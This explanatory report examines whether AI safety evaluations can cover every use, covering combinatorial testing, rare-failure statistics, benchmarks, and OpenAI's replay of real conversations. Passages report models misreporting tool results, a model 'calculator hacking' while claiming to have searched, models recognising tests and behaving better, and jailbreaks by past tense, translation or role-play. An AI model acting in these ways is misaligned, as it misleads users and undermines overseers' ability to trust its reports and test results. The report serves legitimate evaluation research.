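# Whether AI safety evaluations must cover every use or can be left in part to specialists

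## The question and the arithmetic of testing

A general-purpose AI model is a program trained on very large amounts of text, and often images and sound, so that it can answer questions, write documents, summarise speech or operate other software. Companies test these models for harmful behaviour before releasing them, and government institutes and outside researchers run their own tests. People disagree about how many uses the tests should cover. A general-purpose model has more uses than anyone can list, and its makers often learn of a use only after someone has tried it.

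What counts as safe for an AI model depends on how it is used. When a fourteen-year-old asks a model for help with homework, it should not teach false chemistry, should keep sexual content out of the conversation, and should respond sensibly if the child mentions self-harm. A hospital might use the same model to turn recorded consultations into notes for patients' files. The danger there is that the model drops a "not" from a sentence about an allergy, or changes micrograms to milligrams, and a tired doctor signs the note without reading it closely. A software company might give the model access to its code and servers and let it work overnight as an agent, meaning that it takes actions as well as writing answers. The managers there worry that it will delete a database or follow a malicious instruction in a web page. The hospital would learn very little about its own risks from tests of the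 model as a homework helper.

In this report, the *model* is the trained AI. An *application* is a product built around a model, with its own instructions, data, tools and filters, so the homework helper and the note-taker are two applications of one model. The *deployment context* is the setting in which people use an application, including who they are, their language and task, the institution, the connected tools and the stakes. The *developer* trains the model, and the *deployer* (the school, the hospital, the software company) puts an application to use. A *domain specialist* is an expert in the field of use, such as a physician, who may know nothing about testing AI.

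A *safety evaluation* is a test or study meant to support a claim about how likely an AI system is to cause harm. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) also counts studies of harm that has already happened as evaluations, and points out that every evaluation ends in a comparison with some standard of "safe enough". Someone has to choose that standard, and a school may choose a different one from a hospital.

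*External validity* is the degree to which a test result holds outside the conditions of the test. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, gives the example of a written intelligence test that works well on people. A dog would score zero, partly because dogs cannot read, so the score would reveal little about its intelligence. Similarly, a test made for humans may measure something else in an AI system, and a laboratory test may fail to predict what the system does in a hospital.

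### Three answers

One answer to the dispute is *universal coverage*, which requires the developer or a general evaluator to show before release that the model is safe in every deployment context, or in a representative sample of them. Hardly anyone defends the literal version. Burden leans towards a refined one, in which testers measure a model's underlying abilities instead of its scores on particular tests. For a model that solves mazes, they would report the largest maze it can reliably solve rather than the percentage it solved in one set, since the percentage depends on how hard the set was. Measuring abilities well would help predict the model's behaviour in uses that nobody has tried. Burden concedes that this requires a detailed understanding of what makes one task harder than another.

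*Delegation* means leaving the testing of a particular use to someone other than the developer or the general evaluator, usually the deployer, a sector regulator or a domain specialist. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) lean toward delegation in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*. They write that evaluations "cannot be 'one size fits all'" and ask for measures tied to specific tasks, but they do not propose that developers stop testing.

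The remaining answer is to divide the work by type of risk. The developer would test for risks that are much the same wherever the model is used, and others would test for risks that depend on the setting. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) supports some such division on statistical grounds, because common harms and very rare ones need different kinds of evidence. It is less clear where to divide the work, partly because some researchers deny that safety is a property of a model at all.

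### Why nobody can test every combination

Suppose ten features describe a deployment context: the user's age, language and expertise, the task, the institution, the length of the conversation, the attached documents, the connected tools, the stakes, and whether the user means harm. If each feature can take five values, there are 5 to the tenth power, or 9,765,625, combinations. Testing each one once, at one test a minute, would take more than eighteen years. An eleventh feature with five values would raise the number of combinations to almost 49 million.

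Burden calls this the curse of dimensionality, a term from mathematics. The number of tests has to grow exponentially with the number of features to keep the same coverage, meaning the share of situations occurring in use that the tests represent. Ten is not a natural limit either, since users can combine tasks at will. Burden gives the example of a request to solve an equation through poetry in Latin.

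Software engineers have a partial remedy called *combinatorial testing*. They test every combination of any two features, or any three, rather than every full combination. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) give a small example. A program has to run on Windows or Linux, on an Intel or an AMD processor, and over either of two internet protocols, IPv4 and IPv6. That makes eight configurations, but four tests cover every pair. On Windows, the testers try Intel with IPv4 and AMD with IPv6. On Linux, they try Intel with IPv6 and AMD with IPv4.

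Whichever two of the three features one picks, all four possible pairings appear somewhere in the four tests. Mathematicians call such a set of tests, written out as rows, a covering array, and the savings grow quickly with size. Ten features contain 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 possible settings, which makes 1,125 settings to cover. One test covers 45 of them at once. So 25 tests is the lowest conceivable number, and the best array that Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues (2010), in *Covering and radius-covering arrays*, list for this case has 36. Their figures for larger groups of features are these:

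| Features covered together | Settings to cover | Tests in the best array listed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,125 | 36 |
| 3 | 15,000 | 185 |
| 4 | 131,250 | 1,245 |
| 5 | 787,500 | 8,169 |
| 6 | 3,281,250 | 44,368 |
| All 10 | 9,765,625 | 9,765,625 |

Each step down the table, from combinations of two features to combinations of six, multiplies the number of tests by between five and seven. Adding features to the program increases the number of tests much less, because that number rises only with the logarithm of the number of features. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has produced test sets for programs with more than 2,000 features.

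Whether 36 or 185 tests are enough depends on an assumption about how things go wrong, which NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls the interaction rule. The rule is that one or two factors cause most software failures, and progressively fewer failures require three or more factors to coincide. In one web server that Kuhn and colleagues describe, a single value, such as an overlong file name, triggered about 40 per cent of the failures. Pairs of values triggered another 30 per cent, and three or fewer values accounted for almost 90 per cent. NIST has not seen a failure that required more than six factors. If the rule holds, testing all four-way to six-way combinations is nearly as good as testing everything, though NIST says this does not guarantee finding every defect.

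NIST found the rule in conventional software. For AI it is so far a working assumption, and *TestifAI* (2026), which develops a method for testing neural networks, describes it as one. If a harmful answer needs four features to coincide, the 36 tests that cover all pairs can reach at most 36 of the 625 combinations of those features' settings, under 6 per cent. The guarantee also depends on how testers divide the situation into features, as *M$^3$-Test* (2026) shows for models that answer questions about pictures. If testers treat the altered version of the image as one feature and the altered version of the question as another, they must try every image with every question. If they split each "version" into a kind of alteration and its severity, they can still report that they covered all pairs, but with fewer tests and a weaker guarantee.

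A more basic problem is that a single setting in the table, such as "a teenager, in Spanish, with a chemistry question," covers countless different conversations, and a generative model can answer the same words differently on two occasions. Passing one test therefore shows very little about how the model behaves in that setting.

### What a clean record proves

Testers can instead treat use as a stream of conversations, sample it and count the failures. If there are none, a short calculation gives the highest failure rate the result has not ruled out.

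Let p be the chance that a conversation goes wrong, and suppose that the n tests are independent of one another. The chance that all n come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Now look for the value of p at which a clean record would be a piece of luck that happens only one time in twenty:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and so

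p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is about 1 in 1,000. Kaur gives the exact number of tests for that limit as 2,995. If the model then holds 100 million conversations, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 100,000 failures. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the 3,000 tests alone cannot rule out 100,000.

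Surgeons needed the same reminder during the keyhole surgery boom of the 1990s, when some reported series of operations without a death or complication. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) told them to apply the rule before believing that the risk was zero. A hundred operations without a severed bile duct are compatible with a rate as high as 3 per cent.

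Lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million tests without a failure. Makers of driverless cars face the same calculation, with miles in place of tests. Existing test sets are far smaller. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts their usual size at hundreds to thousands of queries, compared with billions of queries a day in use. AdvBench, a public benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule), has 520 harmful requests, and Kaur calculates that a perfect score on it is still consistent with a harm rate as high as 1 in 174. Repetition weakens the evidence further, because benchmarks often contain many variants of one template, and a model that passes one variant will probably pass the others. With families of 25 variants and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, Kaur estimates that a sample is worth only about 29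 per cent of its nominal size, so 3,000 prompts provide as much evidence as fewer than 900 independent ones.

General benchmarks are good at finding common faults, and Kaur does not conclude that they are useless. If a model misbehaves once in 100 conversations, 299 prompts are enough to expose it with 95 per cent probability, and most public benchmarks are larger than that. Rare faults take far more tests to find. Kaur assumes a budget of 100,000 tests and compares the possibility that a model has a given harm rate with the possibility that it has half that rate. If the higher rate is below roughly 1 in 72,000, even passing every test cannot halve the odds that it is the true one. For serious harms this rare, Kaur advises the field to stop asking for larger benchmarks and to require other kinds of evidence.

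Skilled testing can replace some of the volume. In *red teaming*, people or programs deliberately try to make a system behave harmfully. Kaur gives a hypothetical case in which a red-team campaign would succeed against nine in ten unsafe models but only one in ten acceptable ones. If such a campaign fails to produce harmful behavior, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 benchmark prompts without a harmful response, when testing for a 1-in-1,000 harm. But to know that a campaign is that good, testers must first try it on a model they know to be dangerous, and almost no laboratory publishes the results.

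Jones and colleagues found another way to learn more from a small sample. They measure the probability that each query will produce a bad answer, which is seldom exactly zero, rather than just recording whether it did. They then take the ten riskiest queries in the test set, fit a line to how quickly risk rises towards the extreme, and extend the line to the riskiest query they would expect among many thousands. From 900 queries they forecast the worst case among 90,000, and 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value. This method improves on the rule of three, but it assumes, as they acknowledge, that the test queries and the queries in use come from the same distribution.

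### When the tests do not resemble the use

The rule of three also depends on that condition. Suppose the hospital's note-taker fails whenever two people speak at once, and all 3,000 test recordings have one speaker. It passes every test, but on a ward where relatives interrupt nine consultations in ten, it fails in nine out of ten. Kaur makes the general point that harm may occur in situations that tests almost never cover but users encounter almost all the time. Unless something links the tests to actual use, a clean record sets no upper limit on harm, and ten times as many tests of the same kind would not help.

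Kaur also compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. Prompts within the benchmarks resembled one another more than three times as strongly as they resembled the real requests. Some of this difference is intended, since the benchmarks imitate attackers and most users are not attackers. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check how accurate the imitation is.

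In Kaur's account, inferring safety in use from test results therefore requires three conditions. There must be enough tests to tell a real difference from chance. The test inputs must represent the inputs in use. The model must also succeed on inputs outside the test, so that a pass is evidence of a lasting property of the model. A model can fail this last condition by learning to refuse only certain phrasings. Attackers have got past such refusals by putting a forbidden question in the past tense, translating it or making it part of a role-play.

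Different people are better placed to meet each of these conditions, which is a large part of why the dispute is hard to settle. A hospital knows what its consultations sound like, so it can choose representative tests better than any developer. But a hospital that can afford only 300 test recordings cannot get the limit below 1 in 100, however faithful the recordings are. The developer can run hundreds of thousands of tests and knows how models can pass tests they ought to fail, but it has to guess what happens on the ward. Delegating tests to hospitals therefore makes the tests more representative but reduces their number, unless many hospitals pool their results.

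### What there is to measure

So far a "failure" has meant a bad output. Weidinger and colleagues argued in 2023 that outputs are only one of three layers an evaluator has to examine, and misinformation is their main example. At the layer of *capability*, testers ask how often the model produces false statements. At the layer of *human interaction*, they ask whether people believe those statements, which depends on who is reading, for what purpose, and whether the application labels its output. *Systemic impact* concerns wider effects, such as a loss of trust in shared media, and these depend partly on whether a society has fact-checkers and other sources that people trust. Evaluators can work on all three layers at once, and the layers overlap. A red-team exercise, for example, measures both what a model will produce and how much trouble a person must take to misuse it.

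For the note-taker, a capability test counts wrong doses in the notes. A study of human interaction measures how many of those errors doctors catch before they sign. A systemic evaluation might examine what happens to an error after other clinics have copied the file. A model that makes more errors than another could still be safer if its errors are easy to spot, and capability scores alone would then rank the two in the wrong order. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University similarly distinguishes evaluations of a model's outputs from evaluations of its effect on what people do. It warns that many of the measures are proxies for risk, so a good score may not carry over to real use.

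Most testing has stayed at the capability layer. According to the 2025 paper by Weidinger and colleagues, by December 2023 fewer than 6 per cent of evaluations of generative AI considered how people interact with it, and fewer than 10 per cent considered the wider context. Deployers and domain specialists have most to contribute at these two layers. For example, a developer can count a model's errors alone, but someone has to observe doctors at work to see whether they catch those errors.

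### Why researchers look to other fields

AI has a short record, but regulators of drugs, cars and aircraft have divided up the work of testing for decades. The same paper, whose authors include staff of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic as well as university researchers, concludes from those fields that testing improved safety when it tracked performance in the real world. It adds that the idea of a safe product changed as evidence came in. European regulators first judged a car's crashworthiness by what happened to the people inside it, and later added pedestrians and cyclists. The paper also names limits to the comparison. People do use drugs and computers in ways their makers never intended, but generative AI is designed to be open-ended from the start. Its output varies for the same input, and a user may carry on something like a relationship with it for months.

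Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI made the widest comparison. From December 2024 it gathered outside experts on civil aviation, cybersecurity, financial services, genome editing, medical devices, nanoscience, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals. *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* reports that strict testing before release, as in aviation and nuclear energy, gives strong assurance but is slow and expensive to adapt. Testing is more flexible in cybersecurity and bank stress tests, where the thing tested is closely tied to its surroundings, and the results are used as much to inform as to license. The nearest parallels for general-purpose technologies were genome editing and nanoscience. Experts in both found it hard to set risk thresholds in the abstract, and easier once the technology had been applied to a particular use.

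That finding favours delegation, which would suit Microsoft because it sells AI, and rules that attach to particular uses would put part of the cost of testing on its customers. Microsoft also chose the experts and summarised their conclusions. However, it published their case studies alongside the summary, and it asks for better tests of models as well as of finished systems. The finding is only that risks are easier to assess in a particular use. The people responsible for that use may still lack the money, the skill or the access to the model to assess them.

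## General safety benchmarks and tests drawn from real conversations

General safety benchmarks are the most direct attempt to cover every use. Their developers list harms and collect prompts that might bring out each one. They choose a human or automatic judge to separate harmful answers from acceptable ones, and turn the counts into a score. They can then test any chat model with the same prompts, whatever people will use it for.

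### How AILuminate grades a model

MLCommons, a non-profit consortium of technology companies and researchers, maintains a benchmark of this kind called AILuminate. It covers twelve categories of hazard in three groups. Physical hazards include child sexual exploitation and help with weapons that kill indiscriminately. Non-physical hazards include defamation and hate. Contextual hazards include specialised advice on subjects such as health and law, which may be appropriate in one product but dangerous in another.

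The MLCommons benchmark has over 24,000 prompts in each language. MLCommons publishes half of them for practice and keeps the other 12,000 secret for the official test, which it says is meant to stop developers from fitting their systems to the test. A group of AI models judges the responses. To build it, MLCommons combined several openly available safety classifiers and trained them further until the group applied its written standard with acceptable accuracy.

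The benchmark gives each model one of five grades. Four depend on how many violating answers the model gives compared with a reference system, a set of small open models that were among the best of their kind when MLCommons wrote version 1.0. A model is "Poor" if it gives more than three times as many as the reference, "Fair" if it gives more than one and a half times as many, "Good" if it gives between half and one and a half times as many, and "Very Good" if it gives fewer than half as many. "Excellent" requires violations in under 0.1 per cent of answers, which means fewer than 12 in the 12,000 hidden prompts. Because "Very Good" is relative to the reference system, a hospital cannot work out from that grade how often the model would fail.

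Version 1.1 of AILuminate added French in February 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). MLCommons publishes grades in English and French and lists a Chinese version, though it elsewhere describes Chinese and Hindi as still in development. A draft companion benchmark covers jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its refusals. It measures how much a model's safety falls when the same kinds of request come in adversarial wording or with an image. Together, the benchmarks include 59,624 prompts and 477 images and have been used to test 109 models, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that several leading models have earned "Good" or "Very Good" under ordinary use, but that every model tested did worse under attack.

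MLCommons acknowledges that its safety tests don't cover hazards that need a longer conversation or repeated contact, such as bias, because each test consists of one prompt and one answer. It also acknowledges that the tests don't cover actions taken by agents, though a group at MLCommons is working on them. AILuminate tests much of what a school would worry about with the homework helper, but it has no test for a note-taker that changes a dose or a coding agent that deletes a database.

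Newer benchmarks follow the same plan with additions. On 1 December 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched an index that combines four public tests with one of the firm's own, which checks whether refusals hold up under common attacks. The index also measures whether models still answer harmless requests (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). Otherwise, a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

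### Whether a finite list can stand for the rest

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) argues that no finite benchmark can represent general ability. It illustrates this with a museum from a 1974 Sesame Street book that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. The museum has rooms for carrots and for things you find on a wall, but its last door, labelled "Everything Else", leads outside.

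Raji and colleagues were writing about ImageNet, which tests whether a program can name the objects in photographs, and GLUE, a collection of language exercises. Researchers treated high scores on these benchmarks as progress towards general vision and general language understanding. Raji and colleagues argue that if a benchmark measured a general ability, its creators would have chosen the tasks systematically, from some theory of what the ability consists of. Instead, the creators seemed to have assembled tasks from whatever data was at hand, so a high score was evidence about those tasks and little else. This problem is called a lack of *construct validity*, meaning that the test does not measure what it is supposed to measure. Adding tasks does not fix it if the new ones are as arbitrary as the old.

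Raji and colleagues still see a use for benchmarks. They praise an older tradition in which researchers shared a test for one practical job, such as transcribing speech, and could check how well the test reflected that job. They were criticizing tests of ability rather than safety, but a list of twelve hazards also leaves out whatever is not on it. MLCommons avoids the worst of the criticism by publishing what its benchmark excludes. Still, it describes "Good" as a competitive level of safety "for a general-purpose chatbot AI system", and a buyer who sees only the grade may think it covers more than answers to single questions.

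A later review of 445 language-model benchmarks suggests that the problem is widespread (Bean et al., 2025). More than half of the benchmarks had a contested definition of what they measured or no definition at all, and slightly under half came with no argument or evidence that they measured it. Branford and Kraft (2026) summarise the review in *The Benchmark Trap* and conclude that many benchmarks are largely useless. The figures don't support a conclusion that strong, because a benchmark may be sound even if no evidence for it was reported. They do mean that a buyer often has no way to find out whether a benchmark is sound.

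Some evidence supports the other side. Koyejo (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, analysed 1.9 million answers from 61 model configurations in ten languages and found that models refuse different types of harm mainly through one shared mechanism. If that is right, testing a sample of harms can reveal a good deal about harms that nobody listed. Koyejo's statistical model also predicted failures fairly well in a language it had not seen, scoring 0.875 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Burden's refined version of universal coverage depends on results like this. However, the finding applies only to refusals, and a strong tendency to refuse does not protect against errors that involve no harmful request, such as a note-taker dropping a "not".

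### Harms outside the authors' own language

Most lists of harms come from English-speaking teams in a few countries. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that automated testing cannot make up for this, because a program can search a list of harms faster and more cheaply than people can but will not detect that an entry is missing. Gaikwad finds the same pattern in the history of cryptography and medicine, and ran a small experiment to test whether the omissions still matter.

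The experiment used 75 harmful requests from HarmBench, 50 of them plain and 25 with a passage of context. A translation program put them into five other languages. The model tested was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and an even smaller model labelled each answer safe or unsafe.

| Language | Unsafe answers to plain requests (of 50) | Unsafe answers to requests with context (of 25) | Total (of 75) |
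|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hindi | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Swahili | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Bengali | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Yoruba | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Tagalog | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Prompts in the five other languages drew 35 unsafe answers in 375, or 9.3 per cent. Gaikwad calculates that a gap this large would occur by chance about once in 770 tries. That calculation treats the 375 prompts as independent, although they are the same 75 requests in five languages. Comparing each language with English separately avoids this problem. The evidence is weakest for Tagalog, where five requests drew an unsafe answer in translation and a safe one in English. If language made no difference, the chance that all five unsafe answers would be in Tagalog rather than English is one half to the fifth power, or 1 in 32. For Swahili and Bengali it is 1 in 256.

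The difference is probably real for this model, but its size is uncertain. No Yoruba speaker checked the six answers that the judge marked unsafe in the group with context, and the judge may have misclassified some of them. Gaikwad regards the figures as a lower limit, because machine translation removes the slang and local allusions that attacks rely on. But poor translation could also make the figures too high, by garbling requests and answers so that the judge misclassifies them. Gaikwad calls the experiment an existence proof, and also a demonstration of how little such a test requires, since it ran on a personal computer in about two hours.

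In Koyejo's much larger data set, however, 22 of the 61 configurations were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training text. An English score is therefore a poor guide to a model's safety in other languages, which may be better or worse, so testers have to check each language. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the more than 7,000 languages that people speak, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers.

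Abdullahi and colleagues (2026) took a more laborious approach to build UbuntuGuard, a benchmark for African languages. Instead of translating English prompts, they used queries that 155 African experts wrote in their own fields. Gaikwad reports that they found English-centred benchmarks overstate how safe models are in other languages, and that safety filters designed around English become much less accurate when the prompts are fully local. UbuntuGuard delegates only part of the evaluation to specialists. The experts supplied knowledge of what can go wrong that a general evaluator lacks, and the evaluator can then run their queries on any number of models.

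Developers can also add harms to their lists after people report them. Gaikwad accepts that this helps, but points out that incident databases draw mostly on English-language news. The databases are therefore less likely to include a harm in a Yoruba-speaking town, even if developers quickly fix the faults that are reported.

### The same model in two products

Even a benchmark that covered every language and every harm would still test a model, whereas people use applications. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) express this as B = f(M, S, C), where the behaviour B of a system in use depends on the model M, the scaffolding S (its instructions, memory, tools and screens) and the deployment context C.

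They imagine two clinical applications built on the same model. When someone asks about a drug interaction, the first application shows the model's answer unchanged. The second makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The second is plainly safer, but a test of the model alone would give both the same score.

To see what existing tests cover, two outside coders examined 11 prominent benchmarks of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want of it. Five more were added later. The study distinguishes four levels of evidence: the trained model, its single responses to fixed inputs, its interactions over several turns, and the whole system inside an organisation. Most of the evidence came from the second level. None of the 16 benchmarks scored whether an answer helps the user to check it, for example by citing a source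 or flagging doubt. This matters a great deal for the note-taker, since a tired doctor is more likely to catch a wrong dose if the note marks it as uncertain. The coders could give partial credit but chose the stricter reading in borderline cases, so a benchmark that scored zero may still touch on the matter. The 16 benchmarks are also only a selection of those that exist.

How far a good application can make up for what a model lacks depends on the model. Vishwarupe and colleagues tested this with three leading models and 180 transcripts. An instruction to help users verify the answers raised one model to the top score and had no measurable effect on another. A deployer who switches an application to a different model therefore has to test it again.

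Whether real conversations make a benchmark more realistic depends a good deal on what testers do with them. Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from rival models, earned some credit on four of the eight features in the audit. Arena-Hard, which uses prompts filtered from Chatbot Arena, earned credit on one.

### Replaying conversations through a new model

Developers can respond to much of this criticism by sampling real uses instead of imagining them, since they already hold millions of records of what people do with their models. OpenAI researchers describe the method in most detail in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026).

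The researchers begin with a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, from which software has removed account details and other identifying information. They delete everything after one of the user's messages in each conversation and have the new, unreleased model write the next reply. Automated auditors search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has yet listed. For each kind already listed, a grader model with fixed instructions counts how often it occurs, and that frequency becomes the forecast. After the release, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

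The test questions now come from real use, and models have more trouble recognising that they are being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to pick out tests, it labelled at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts from conventional evaluations as tests. It did the same for 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of replayed ones, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

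Replaying real conversations can also reveal harms that no one thought to test for. OpenAI discovered that GPT-5.1 engaged in "calculator hacking", using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had done a search. Williams and colleagues later ran their audit on replayed conversations and found that it would have caught this behaviour before release. The result concerns only one fairly common behaviour, and they treat it as limited evidence.

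Agents are harder to replay, because their next step depends on files and websites that have changed since. Running an untested agent on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI used a second model to simulate the tools, giving it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a store of past tool responses and read-only access to the network. Another model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. Giving the simulator these aids raised the rate at which the other model mistook the simulated session for the real one from 11.6 per cent to 49.5 per cent, about what guessing would produce.

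### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in three releases. OpenAI reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 7. The correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which is less impressive than it looks because some misbehaviours are a hundred times as common as others, and even a crude guess would get the order roughly right.

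The simplest crude guess is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the replay forecasts were closer than that guess in 11 categories out of 20 and no better on average. These are some of the results, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | Old model's rate | Replay forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
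| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating facts the model has reasoned are untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay correctly predicted that misstatements about tools would triple. It also predicted that calculator hacking would almost disappear, but the true rate was 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay system and the live one. They estimate that a perfect copy of the live system would have reduced the worst error to about 2.5-fold. Replay did better than the crude guess in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by half or more, but a developer deciding whether to release a model does not yet know which rates will change.

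Replay has a clearer advantage over OpenAI's standard tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave. For large changes in harmful-content categories, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases and the standard tests in 7. Three of the standard tests' six misses concerned extremism, where the prompts drew no violations from any model and so gave no direction. When small changes are included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the standard tests in 16. The GPT-5.4 forecasts were also made only partly in advance. The researchers improved their system after the release, though they fixed the final forecasts before looking at the outcomes, and they later corrected errors in the data for the comparisons.

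Outside testers can rarely run these tests because user conversations are private. As OpenAI acknowledges, the best evidence about a model is often available only to the company that built it. Williams and colleagues therefore tried 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors had agreed to its release. With WildChat, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Tests using it identified the better-behaved of two models 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. An outside institute could use WildChat for useful rough checks, but the conversations came from ChatGPT users and may fit other companies' models less well.

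### Failures too rare to appear in the sample

OpenAI does not expect replay to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Misbehaviour that nobody has listed is even harder to detect, because auditors may need several examples before they notice a pattern. In the GPT-5.4 study, which used about 700,000 conversations, the researchers could rule out new kinds of misbehaviour only above a rate of roughly 1 in 35,000. At a billion messages a day, misbehaviour just below that rate would occur about 28,000 times daily.

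To go below the floor, testers have to extrapolate, as Jones and colleagues did from the riskiest queries in their test set. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) builds on the same idea. Let F(τ) be the share of queries whose chance of a harmful answer is no higher than some threshold τ. If users send n independent queries, the chance that every one stays within the threshold is F(τ)ⁿ, and so

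chance of at least one riskier query = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ

Suppose one query in 10,000 lies above the threshold. After 10,000 queries, the chance of having met at least one is 63 per cent, and after 100,000 it is almost certain. F is hard to estimate near its upper end, where the sample contains few queries or none. To estimate it there, researchers borrow extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

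The method worked well in a trial that used 30 per cent of 7,725 queries to predict the risk on the rest. However, the queries consisted of only 309 requests, each worded in 25 ways. Unless the split kept all versions of a request together, most of the "unseen" queries had paraphrases in the sample, which would make prediction easier than it is with new users.

Jones and colleagues suggest keeping test queries close to real ones by drawing them from past use or a small trial release, and updating the forecast as new queries arrive. Replay could supply the queries from past use. Williams and colleagues propose that testers over-sample risky conversations and then correct for the bias, but they have not yet built this step into their method.

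### Conversations that nobody replays

The ChatGPT sample excluded business accounts, traffic from other companies' software, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had declined to share their data. It would therefore leave out a hospital's note-taker built on an OpenAI model. The hospital also should not give records of its consultations to a developer.

Some deployers run their own simulations. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank does this for its customer-service agents. Nubank can simulate 100 conversations in under ten minutes, and these tests have exposed failed calls to the bank's tools before any customer encountered them. The simulation uses stand-ins for tools that change something, such as a customer's record, so it cannot show what an error would do inside the bank's systems. By the rule of three, 100 conversations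 without a failure are also compatible with a failure rate of 3 per cent. Nubank bases its final decisions on trials with live customers.

No one can test new uses by replaying old conversations, because there are none to replay. Williams and colleagues also warn that their results do not show how well the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. Random samples may also include too few conversations from small groups of users. If one conversation in 100,000 is in Yoruba, a random sample of 200,000 will contain about two. People may also stop using a model that works badly for them, and later samples will then leave them out. A benchmark like UbuntuGuard can include as many prompts for such groups as its designers choose.

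Replay also depends on a judge that recognises harm. OpenAI's graders look for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the latest reply, and the auditors who search for new kinds look only for misaligned conduct, such as deceiving the user. For several categories, the graders read the model's written reasoning, which may stop being informative if later models reason less openly. Evidence that automated judges are reliable is generally thin. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on testing agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between judges. It also cites an airline-booking benchmark on which agents that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the tasks.

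Some errors don't show in the text itself. If the note-taker writes "milligrams" where the doctor said "micrograms", the sentence is still fluent and polite and breaks no content rule. A judge with only the note and a list of forbidden content would pass it, though a pharmacist might notice that the dose is implausible.

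## Driverless cars and their approved driving conditions

Benchmarks and replayed conversations test models that people may use for almost anything. By contrast, companies that run driverless cars let them drive themselves only on certain roads and in certain conditions, and allow more as the evidence grows. The developer still does the testing rather than delegating it, but only has to show that the car is safe on those roads and in those conditions. The main example is Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which runs driverless taxis in more than a dozen American metropolitan areas.

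### How many miles it takes to prove a car safe

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013 and 32,719 people died in crashes, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to travel about 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher.

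A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles. If one person died, the same level of confidence would require about 435 million miles. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, points out that 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in six weeks. But putting that many cars on the road would mean releasing the product before the test was finished.

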